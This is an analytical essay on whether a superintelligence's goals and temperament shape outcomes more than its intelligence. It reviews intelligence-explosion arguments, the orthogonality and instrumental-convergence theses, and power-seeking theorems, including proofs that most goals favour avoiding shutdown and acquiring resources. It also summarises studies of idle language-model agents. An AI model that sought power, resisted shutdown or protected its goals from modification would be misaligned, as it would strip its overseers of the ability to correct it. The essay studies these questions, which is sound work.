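# Whether a superintelligence's goals and temperament would determine outcomes more than its intelligence

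## The claim and what it compares

A superintelligence would be an artificial intelligence (AI) much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one. The claim is that its goals and temperament (how it is disposed to pursue those goals) may matter more than its intelligence, because high intelligence does not by itself produce self-improvement, discovery or a changed world. Most of the statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists who have argued about the prospect since the 1950s have instead started from the machine's intelligence. They reason that a system far smarter than people would design still smarter systems, make the discoveries that have eluded human scientists and end up deciding what happens to everyone.

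### Intelligence that feeds on itself

The statistician I. J. Good gave the older picture its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than any human could. The better machine could then do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

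The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as numbered premises, which makes its assumptions easier to see. It depends on a "proportionality thesis", that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows nearly 14,000-fold over a hundred generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, so there is no intelligence explosion.

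The argument also assumes that machines will use their abilities. Chalmers, one of its most careful defenders, says a sequence of ever better machines follows if each machine "does what it is capable of". He calls anything that stops a capable system from using its capacity a defeater, and he counts disinclination as one, alongside disasters and active prevention. So by his account, a machine that could design its successor but doesn't care to is an exception to the argument.

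In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, working up to that of a baby Newton, then teaching the machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. He conceded that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with something better, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This would address a machine's fear of being replaced, but not a complete lack of interest in improvement.

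Good emphasized goals from the start when he considered whether the explosion would benefit people. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that whether the result was utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that it would be important to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In the later paper, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes this sentence without the proviso. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes it in full in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and objects that such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are tools of rabbits.

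In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), the neuroscientist Ed Boyden raised an early doubt about whether an intelligence explosion would continue, as well as about where it would lead. He argued that intelligence alone does not change the world, and that the loop of machines designing machines might soon stop unless their motivation kept pace with their intelligence.

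### Terms

Comparing the effects of intelligence and goals requires defining them separately. Intelligence is skill at finding means to ends across many kinds of problem, whatever those ends are. A person who can still get across the city when the trains stop shows intelligence, whether they are going to a hospital or to a burglary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word in nearly this sense in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

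A superintelligence would outperform every human at almost everything, by the kind of margin a pocket calculator has only in arithmetic. Authors differ on how wide the margin must be. Chalmers reserves the term "superintelligence" for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring something about. A dog scratching at the door to get out is an agent, but a dictionary is not, however much information it contains. Whether intelligence requires agency is disputed. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) drew attention to an argument by the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do have human-level intelligence. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.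 A critic in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* objected that they never really address the worry that general intelligence requires agency. But if intelligence is skill at finding means to ends, an oracle can be very intelligent without initiating any action.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. If someone saves money to visit a sister abroad, the visit is the final goal and saving the money is an instrumental one. Temperament is the set of stable dispositions that shape how an agent pursues its goals, such as drive, caution, patience, honesty and appetite for risk. Two equally skilled drivers going to the same town differ in temperament if one overtakes on blind bends and the other waits until the road ahead is clear.

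### How a definition can settle the matter in advance

Some authors define intelligence much more broadly. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, discuss an influential example by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter turn this into a sum:

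Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is how well the agent does in that environment, w is the environment's weight, and the sum runs over all environments. The total, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

If some of the environments in the sum contain people who resist, this definition nearly coincides with a definition of power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including against others' wishes. "A superintelligence would be powerful" is then true, but only by definition. That is no reason to think that a particular machine, such as one that writes excellent proofs, is a superintelligence of this kind.

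The broad definition also includes temperament. A gifted student who never gets out of bed achieves few goals in any environment, so the student would count as unintelligent. Drive would then be part of intelligence, and nobody could claim that it matters more than intelligence.

If intelligence is defined narrowly, as skill with the kind of abstract problems found in exams, its link to power is an empirical claim, and anyone who makes it needs to give evidence. Bostrom's definition is between the narrow and broad ones, since it includes planning but not the money, trust or opportunity that a plan may require. An argument can go wrong if the definition changes partway through, so that test scores show a system is intelligent in the narrow sense but the conclusion about its power relies on the broad sense.

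The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that intelligence can be cleanly separated from goals. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a talk in which she called it a fallacy to characterise intelligence "purely", without regard to an agent's goals, biases, strategies and limitations. She argued that human learning depends on motivations such as curiosity and on objectives such as cooperation. If the same is true of machines, designers cannot change a system's goals at will while keeping its intelligence fixed. However, her evidence is about how people become intelligent, and an ability that needed curiosity to develop might still serve quite different goals afterwards.

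### Is there one thing to have more of?

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that there is a scale with people somewhere on it and a machine higher up, as "far smarter than us" suggests. They define intelligence broadly, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. But there are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to list and weigh them. One scoring model may give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, gives it a very different score. This is an objection to the weights in Legg and Hutter's sum.

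Whether intelligences can be ordered linearly matters to Good's argument because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, a curve of exploding intelligence can't be plotted without such an ordering. They expect AI to remain "strange", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others in combinations that no human shows. They think this is much more likely than a system that beats people at virtually everything.

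Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, agree that intelligence is not a single quantity. They add that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power. They make both points in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But they deny that this offers any safety, because animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and humans still outclass chimpanzees. I think their reply succeeds against anyone who concludes that there is no decisive gap in intelligence just because intelligence has many dimensions.

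 It leaves open whether such a gap will appear, and which abilities would have to be on the far side of it.

Chalmers restates Good's argument without the word "intelligence". He starts with a capacity G, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself because systems with more of it can build systems with still more. He then supposes that H, a capacity people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, rises with G. If G explodes, so does H. The argument doesn't need a single scale, but it does require showing separately that each H correlates with G. Chalmers finds this correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and he lists the capacity to take over the world among those worth asking about.

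There is a little evidence on how closely abilities correlate in AI systems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyses the scores of 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 tests. On five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, which 19 of the models had all taken, a single underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation among models, compared with the 40 to 60% typical of human test batteries. Part of this is because later models are better at everything, and removing the time trend lowered the figure to 77%. On a battery of four tests, the figure fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after "reasoning" models arrived in September 2024, but the 64% is based on only four models and so is weak evidence. More important here, all of these are examination-style tests, so a strong common factor among them would not show that the same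 models are good at winning an election or running a factory.

Oldenburg and colleagues observe that people who believe in a single universal intelligence tend to see superintelligence as the main danger, while those who believe in many kinds look for separate dangers in separate domains. They also note a problem with the second view. If every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and it becomes more useful to ask how dangerous a system is to others.

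### What "determine more" can mean

Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that the outcome for people equals a system's aim times its reach. Aim is −1 if the system's goal is bad for people, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it is good. Reach is how much the system can change, and is 1, 10 or 100.

| | Reach 1 | Reach 10 | Reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim −1 | −1 | −10 | −100 |
| Aim 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
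| Aim +1 | +1 | +10 | +100 |

Changing the aim moves the outcome by up to 200 at reach 100, but by only up to 2 at reach 1. Changing the reach moves the outcome by up to 99 at aim +1, and not at all at aim 0. Which factor determines more therefore depends on how much each could realistically vary. If competition drives every developer's system to reach 100 and nobody can control the aims, only the aims determine whether the future is good or bad. If developers can reliably produce an aim of +1, and physical limits hold some systems at reach 1, differences in outcome come entirely from reach.

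A superintelligence's reach depends on its motivation and circumstances as well as its intelligence. Chalmers remarks that someone with the capacity to do a thing will do it if sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances. A listless superintelligence might therefore have little reach, and so might an energetic one that nobody trusts with money or machinery. Temperament can thus change how large the outcome is, as well as whether it is good or bad.

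The other is that the aim may change as reach grows. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. At reach 1, this looks like a clear case of aim 0. At reach 100, the system might try to get all the matter it can to build computers, and people would be in the way, which makes the aim −1. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so aims could vary enormously. But his instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. The stronger that convergence is, the less it matters to bystanders which of those final goals the system has.

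Much of the disagreement is about these ranges. Those who think intelligence mostly determines the outcome expect reach to grow very large and most aims to turn out alike in practice. Those who think goals mostly determine it expect aims to stay varied, and perhaps open to choice. A third group expects competition and institutions to outweigh both, because rivals, laws and markets limit what any one system can do and influence which aims its makers give it.

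For a system far smarter than us to decide our fate, several conditions have to hold, and any of them could fail while the others hold. The system has to have goals, or it will not start anything, and those goals have to lead it to seek power. It has to make discoveries, which may take laboratories and time as well as thought. In Good's version of the argument, it also has to be able and willing to improve itself. It has to turn its abilities into power over people, who can refuse, bargain or switch it off. If it gains that power, what happens to those people depends on how it treats beings weaker than itself. Existing AI systems give some indication of whether ability and temperament vary independently. Any developer who wants to choose a system's temperament has to preserve that choice through training and under competitive pressure.

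## Whether intelligence brings motives with it

Some writers expect that intelligence will bring no drive with it and that builders will have to add one. Others expect a sufficiently clever mind to work out which goals are worth having and adopt them. Experiments with language models suggest that neither happens reliably, and that a system's motives come mostly from its training.

### The machine that can't be bothered

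In MIT Technology Review, Boyden says that human achievement takes dogged pursuit of a goal against obstacles, sometimes to the point of delusion, and that this doggedness is at odds with intelligence. Science fiction usually gives its machines plenty of drive, as in *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2*, but Boyden finds Marvin, the robot in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, just as plausible. Marvin has an enormous intellect but no big goal, and he spends most of his time sitting around and complaining.

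Intelligence might even lead a machine to give up its ambitions. Boyden imagines a mind that calculates that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, concludes that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and plays video games for the rest of its existence. That would end Good's loop, which depends on every machine wanting to build the next. Designers would therefore have to give the first machine both a motive and a lasting desire to pass motivation on to its successors.

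A small loss of drive from each machine to the next is enough to stop an intelligence explosion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine at full drive would make its successor 10% more intelligent, that the gain is proportional to drive, and that each machine passes on nine-tenths of its drive. After a hundred generations, intelligence would have grown about 2.65-fold, compared with nearly 14,000-fold in Chalmers's example.

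Boyden also worries about machines that do have goals. A more intelligent being can imagine more courses of action, but its resources are still limited, and comparing a vast number of options to choose one may be very hard. Its motivation can also be hijacked, as addictive drugs hijack human motivation by simulating the satisfactions people seek. A mind that keeps inventing more engrossing entertainment may become absorbed in it.

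Boyden describes the result as a fixed point, the opposite of a singularity. In mathematics, a fixed point is a value that a function returns unchanged. The fixed point of "halve and add 5" is 10. Applying the function repeatedly, starting from 2, gives 6, 8, 9 and 9.5, approaching 10. Repeated invention might similarly settle into a state that stops changing. Boyden's example is a peaceful and very boring society of people who watch online videos forever.

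Complaining and playing video games are motivated behaviour, so a machine that did them would have small ambitions rather than none. The death of the sun would discourage only a mind that wanted its works to last that long. Paralysis from having too many options looks like bad planning, and a much better planner should be less prone to it. Hijacking is the most convincing of these possibilities, because existing programs do something similar. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, mentions video game AIs that move in circles indefinitely, collecting rewards without playing the game as its designers intended.

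In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski makes fun of the assumption that an AI will want to improve itself whatever its goals are. He lists this as the last of six premises behind Bostrom's case for worry and calls it the most American of them. His counterexample is a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who mostly lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. Cegłowski also thinks that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, so an AI that loved paperclips might write poems about them instead of turning the universe into them.

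One intelligent roommate with no drive to improve himself is enough to refute the claim that every intelligent agent will try to do so. He is weak evidence about what machines will usually be like, because developers can discard an idle system and train another. Bostrom expects simple motivations rather than complex ones, because he thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a particular island, than one with humanlike values. Instrumental convergence is the main reply to the view that an intelligent machine might have no drive, but it applies only if the machine already has some goal.

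### Drives that come from evolution

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people readily imagine a clever machine would want to rule because humans are social primates, and natural selection favoured those who gained status in the group. Intelligence and the wish to dominate therefore occur together in people, but intelligence does not produce the wish. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues similarly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that being smart is different from wanting something, and that human intelligence happens to come from a competitive process.

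Bostrom, who is much more worried about AI, accepts most of this. He says it would not be surprising if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury, predators and its offspring, because it would have evolved too. If it came from a social species, it might also resent free-riders and care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

Zador, LeCun and Pinker are right that intelligence doesn't bring rivalry with it. But if a machine has no inborn wish to dominate because it didn't evolve among rivals, it has no inborn sympathy either, because it didn't evolve among kin. To conclude that the machine would be harmless, they also need to explain what it would want instead.

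Bostrom allows that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the motives of the original. A language model could also acquire some evolved motives, without evolving itself, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of people who compete, help, boast and take revenge.

A machine with no wish to dominate could still work for a person who has one. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out the premises of a podcast interview in which LeCun responds to this risk. He predicts that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as the AIs trying to manipulate them, and that the assistants will block such attempts much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. This prediction about defences could be wrong even if he is right about evolution.

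### Whether a clever enough mind would be good

Intelligence might bring better drives than human ones, even if it doesn't bring human drives. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that all agents, to be consistent, must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. On a view like this, a superintelligence would understand the argument and act on it.

Bostrom argues in his orthogonality thesis that intelligence does not have to bring particular motives with it. Skill at finding effective plans can serve any goal, so having that skill does not determine the goal. He draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume is right, a machine could learn that kindness is good without wanting to be kind.

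The thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs motivate action by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a very intelligent machine might never acquire those beliefs. Bostrom also discusses a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, saying only that the man could still be superb at planning, which is what intelligence means in the thesis.

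The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent. He claims that a highly intelligent agent could exist with any other goal, and he supports this by considering what someone who denied it would have to believe. Suppose a powerful being gives a human society a million years and huge resources to design an effective machine with a certain goal, and threatens to destroy the society if it fails. Anyone who thinks the goal is incompatible with intelligence has to believe that the society would fail, that no pattern of rewards could train such a machine, and that no environment could evolve one.

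Armstrong's argument is a strong reason to think an immoral superintelligence is possible. It includes no estimate of how often real development would produce one. The only lesson he draws for designers is that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they have to work on the goals directly.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) object to how the standard argument for catastrophe uses the orthogonality thesis. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They think the first premise is true of general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes stepping back from a task to ask whether it is worth doing. They think the second is true only of instrumental intelligence,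 which is skill at reaching a goal that someone has supplied. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. In the standard argument, this system can think that it won't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently can't think that killing all humans would be bad, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Real game-playing programs play at a superhuman level and pose no such danger, because they process only the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could think about bank robbery and world domination would be unable to think about ethics.

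Dung replies that it need not stop. A superintelligence could have every thought on the list and write the world's best ethics papers without being motivated by any of it. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will judge any proposal to change that goal by how many paperclips would result, and it will nearly always find that the change would lead to fewer. People do revise their goals, but Dung suggests comparing a machine's final goal to a basic biological drive, such as the need for oxygen, which people can't get rid of by reflecting on it.

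Müller and Cannon anticipate something like this reply and ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation. Dung considers the strongest case that it isn't, which combines moral realism and moral internalism. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths. Moral internalism, in its strong form, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. If both views are correct and the moral truths are knowable, a superintelligence would know them and want to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of the specialists in this area accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism, so at most 41% could have favoured both.

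Dung points out, without disputing either view, that internalism is a claim about what counts as a "moral judgement". If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone without hesitation, a strong internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this conclusion does not change what the machine did.

I find this convincing for a machine with a single fixed goal, but less so for one with many goals and no settled ranking among them. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. A machine with conflicting goals might do the same, and change its goals as a result. Its intelligence could help it reorganise its motives, but the direction of the change would still depend on the goals it started with.

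Intelligence might more plausibly lead to good goals through learning. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, and he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as support. If he is right, an immoral superintelligence would be possible but unusual. Dung counters that developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including a meaningless one, but he admits that this may not hold for the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

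### Agents with nothing to do

A more direct way to look for motives is to leave an AI system running without a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, did this with six models from four companies, running each three times. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. After every response, the software restarted the agent with its own notes, for ten cycles.

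The agents stayed active in all 18 runs, and what they did depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent studied ant colonies, designed a search algorithm in which "negative pheromone" marks bad routes, wrote a simulation it had no way to run, and found four bugs by working through the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized about its own nature in all three of its runs. Other agents experimented on themselves. One of Google's Gemini agents predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but began by reading its notes instead and recorded this as an exciting discovery.

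No agent asked for greater capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether the models would have kept going unaided. They chose what to explore, but much of their persistence came from the set-up. The instructions described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore, and the software restarted it automatically.

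With less encouragement, agents can show much less initiative. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, most of them small or a generation or more old, access to the files of fictional public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing. The files contained problems that needed attention. In 1,800 runs, the agents received open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want." They read the records in 97% of these runs, but in 80% they wrote nothing before their time or their 50 turns ran out. Much of what they did was reread files. When told instead to write a short summary, agents produced something in 86% of runs.

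So most of these models could work but did not start unless someone told them to. This is partly because of the design, since the agents could not ask a person questions and nothing happened in the files to prompt them. In about a third of the open-ended runs, they said they needed an instruction. A human employee in the same position might also spend the day rereading files.

The differences between models are harder to explain away. Under the open-ended instructions, the share of runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task ranged from 0% for Google's Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, an even smaller model, though most of what Apertus wrote was boilerplate. For DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than either, the share was 1.7%. A follow-up instructed models to look at the files and see what needed doing. Nine of the models worked on one of the waiting problems in only 3% of runs. The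 newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced the tenth, did so in 87%, although 35% of its runs also produced a file that contradicted the records.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 a simulated body, an island with a few movable objects, and 30 hours. The agents climbed hills, stacked blocks, bowled, invented rules for themselves and ran experiments. Six discovered that a block goes much higher if the thrower is in mid-jump, which the researchers did not know their simulator allowed. One accidentally threw a ring into the sea and built a stone heart in memory of it. The agents behaved more like Cegłowski's paperclip poet than like a machine that picks one goal and maximises it.

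These agents had a file describing them as naturally curious and easily bored. To test whether the file explained their behavior, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without it and with shorter instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Keeping the file but changing the model made a large difference. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did far less, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time tidying their notes or resting.

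Each company's model ran in that company's own coding software, so the software may account for part of the gap. Szeider used the same software for every model and still found strong differences, so training is the more likely cause. He suggests that GPT-5 and o3 invent projects because their training favours completing tasks.

One result suggests that initiative grows with ability. When another AI model scored the island agents for playfulness, those based on Claude Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as those based on Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model. But the two models may differ in training as well as ability, and the results for Apertus and DeepSeek point the other way.

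### Investigating without being curious

Discovery requires a motive to look into things one doesn't understand. Current agents are often poor at this. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) placed ready-made solutions where agents would come across them. In one set of tests, the agents saw documentation in over 90% of attempts for a command that would return the complete solution, but used the command in fewer than 7%. A reluctance to cheat could also lower that figure, but Engländer attributes it to a failure to investigate unexpected information.

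Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, define curiosity without mentioning feelings. A curious system predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions partly for what they will teach it, and keeps what it has learned. A system with the most open-ended form of curiosity also decides what to investigate. They argue that few current agents meet these conditions. By their definition, trying many varied ideas is not curiosity if the agent has no estimate of which test would teach it most.

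If curiosity is a computation, a machine may not need the emotion. Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another page on the website for their book. People investigate because discovery feels good. A different sort of mind could estimate how useful a piece of information would be and go and get it when the benefit exceeded the cost. The standard formula is:

value of information = E[max E(U | a, answer)] − max E(U | a)

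U is how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, a is an action, and E is an average weighted by probability. The first term is how well the agent expects to do if it can learn the answer before choosing its best action, and the second is how well it expects to do if it must choose now. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a £1,000 chest is buried in a patch of ground, and digging costs £50. Digging without checking loses £40 on average, so the agent would not dig. With a perfect metal detector, it would dig only when the chest was there, gaining £950 in 1% of cases, or £9.50 on average. The information is therefore worth £9.50, and renting the detector for £4 is worthwhile.

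One objection is that nobody could have estimated the value of the most valuable discoveries in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a machine could learn this from history too, and adopt a policy of always checking strange noises, and of checking odd patches of ground when that takes little effort. They also argue that a machine does not need boredom, because it can calculate when to stop repeating what works and try something new.

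This answers part of Boyden's argument. A machine that calculates the value of information can use it to choose among many possible inquiries, and it has no pleasure in discovery that a puzzle game could exploit. Artificial curiosity can have that weakness. Amayuelas and colleagues explain that a program rewarded for seeing things it didn't predict can get stuck watching television static, which it never learns to predict. A machine with a goal that extends into the future also has a reason to give its successor the same goal, so Boyden's designers might not need to add a separate desire to pass motivation on.

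But the calculation cannot give the agent a goal. If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, U is the same whatever it does, both terms of the formula are equal, and information has no value. Marvin could do the calculation perfectly and still do nothing. The machines in Yudkowsky and Soares's examples all have a goal from the start, such as filling the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Calculated inquiry can therefore replace the feeling of curiosity but not the drive behind it, and Boyden is right that the drive has to come from somewhere.

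Boyden may be wrong that a fixed point would be peaceful. In another of their examples, a superintelligence wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It spends its first million years using up a galaxy to try every plausible recipe. Then it turns the remaining billion galaxies into cheesecake made from the best recipe, and eats that until the end of time. This outcome is as static and boring as anything Boyden describes, but it leaves nothing for anyone else.

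## Whether almost any goal leads to seeking power

The cheesecake-eater has a trivial goal, but it still uses up every galaxy it can reach. If Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is right, nearly any other goal would lead a very capable machine to do something similar, so people could predict much of its behaviour from its intelligence alone.

### What nearly every agent could use

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. According to Omohundro, a system with goals will try to protect itself from harm, protect its goals from modification, acquire resources, use them efficiently and improve itself. For example, according to his web page *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess-playing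 robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it will seek more of both. Systems like this also have a reason to copy themselves and scatter the copies, since losing any one copy then matters less.

Bostrom lists five shared instrumental goals: survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't normally feel a drive to fill out their tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble. A machine could likewise protect its existence as a means to its goals, without fearing death.

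He also gives exceptions. An agent whose goals are visible to others might decide to value keeping its promises for its own sake, because others would then offer it better deals. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence. And an agent that arrives after its rivals have taken everything within reach may have nothing left to acquire. The case for unlimited acquisition is therefore much stronger for a superintelligence with no serious rivals than for one machine among many.

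### Two doors

A small example shows why the thesis is plausible. A robot stands in front of two doors and can't come back once it has gone through one. One door opens onto a garden, and the other onto a corridor that leads to a library, a workshop and a kitchen. Suppose the robot cares only about where it ends up, and each of the four places is equally likely to be its favourite. Without knowing which one it prefers, we can predict a 75% chance that it will take the corridor, because three of the four places are there. With 99 rooms off the corridor, the figure would be 99%.

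Now suppose the builders train their robots to love gardens, and the training succeeds in 95% of them. Only 5% take the corridor, and adding another 96 rooms doesn't change that share, because the robots that love gardens still go to the garden. Training can also raise the share that take the corridor. If the builders train their robots to finish large construction projects, nearly all of them will head for the workshop, so well over 75% will take the corridor.

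The 75% is the share of robots with random preferences that take the corridor, or the probability that an observer would assign without knowing which robot this is. Each robot goes to its favourite destination, so none has a 75% inclination to take the corridor. How well the example applies to real machines depends on how closely their goals resemble a random draw.

### Counting futures

In 2021, the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of the two-door result. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, outlines their model before criticising it. An agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward one step later counts for only a fraction γ as much. The power of a state s is

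Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward of an agent that starts in s and makes the best possible choices. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns the future. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state therefore has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well under many different reward functions.

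Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking an assignment of rewards to states and shuffling which state gets which reward. If the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, then at least as many shufflings give the first state more power as give the second more. A second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, moving towards the wider set of futures also tends to be the best choice. In their example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Shutdown leads only to more shutdown, so under most shufflings, staying on is the better choice. They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

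Thorstad's best objection is to the shuffling. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, so most ways of shuffling his values would lead him to commit some crime. But he did not narrowly escape being a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing, not from shuffling. The same reasoning explains why the trained robot was indifferent to the number of rooms.

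Thorstad also shows that counting states can give absurd predictions. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most shufflings favour it over both rooms. Either designers can make dangerous agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would notice that one sheep-counting state is much like another. He has sympathy for the second answer, but anyone who gives it can no longer use the number of states to predict what an agent will prefer.

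### Which predictions survive random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, has random desires. If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, with no later choices, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are and even if one would bring her a fortune. This result is less damaging to Bostrom than it sounds, because resources are supposed to be useful for later choices, and Sia has no later choices in this case.

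Gallow finds three biases when there are more options or more stages. One is that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with one certain outcome is a single random draw, which may be very high or very low, while the value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of many draws, so it tends to be middling and is less often the best on offer. In one illustration with three acts, the probabilities of Sia choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance, and becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, since it is hard to foresee what one will choose afterwards.

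Sia also leans towards acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize every day and the game ends when she takes one. As in the corridor example, she will probably wait on the first day, because only one prize is available now and all the others come later. Her remaining bias, which Bostrom predicted, is towards keeping her present desires.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources. He uses an example to show that having more choices is not the same as staying alive. Sia, an AI with random desires, can either take a safe option that leaves her no more choices or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is likely to play, since playing leads to more choices. The example works only because her desires can treat being alive after one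 round and being alive after two as entirely different outcomes. A machine that cared only about digits of pi would take the safe option if being alive meant more digits. Gallow would reply that we aren't justified in assuming Sia's desires are that simple.

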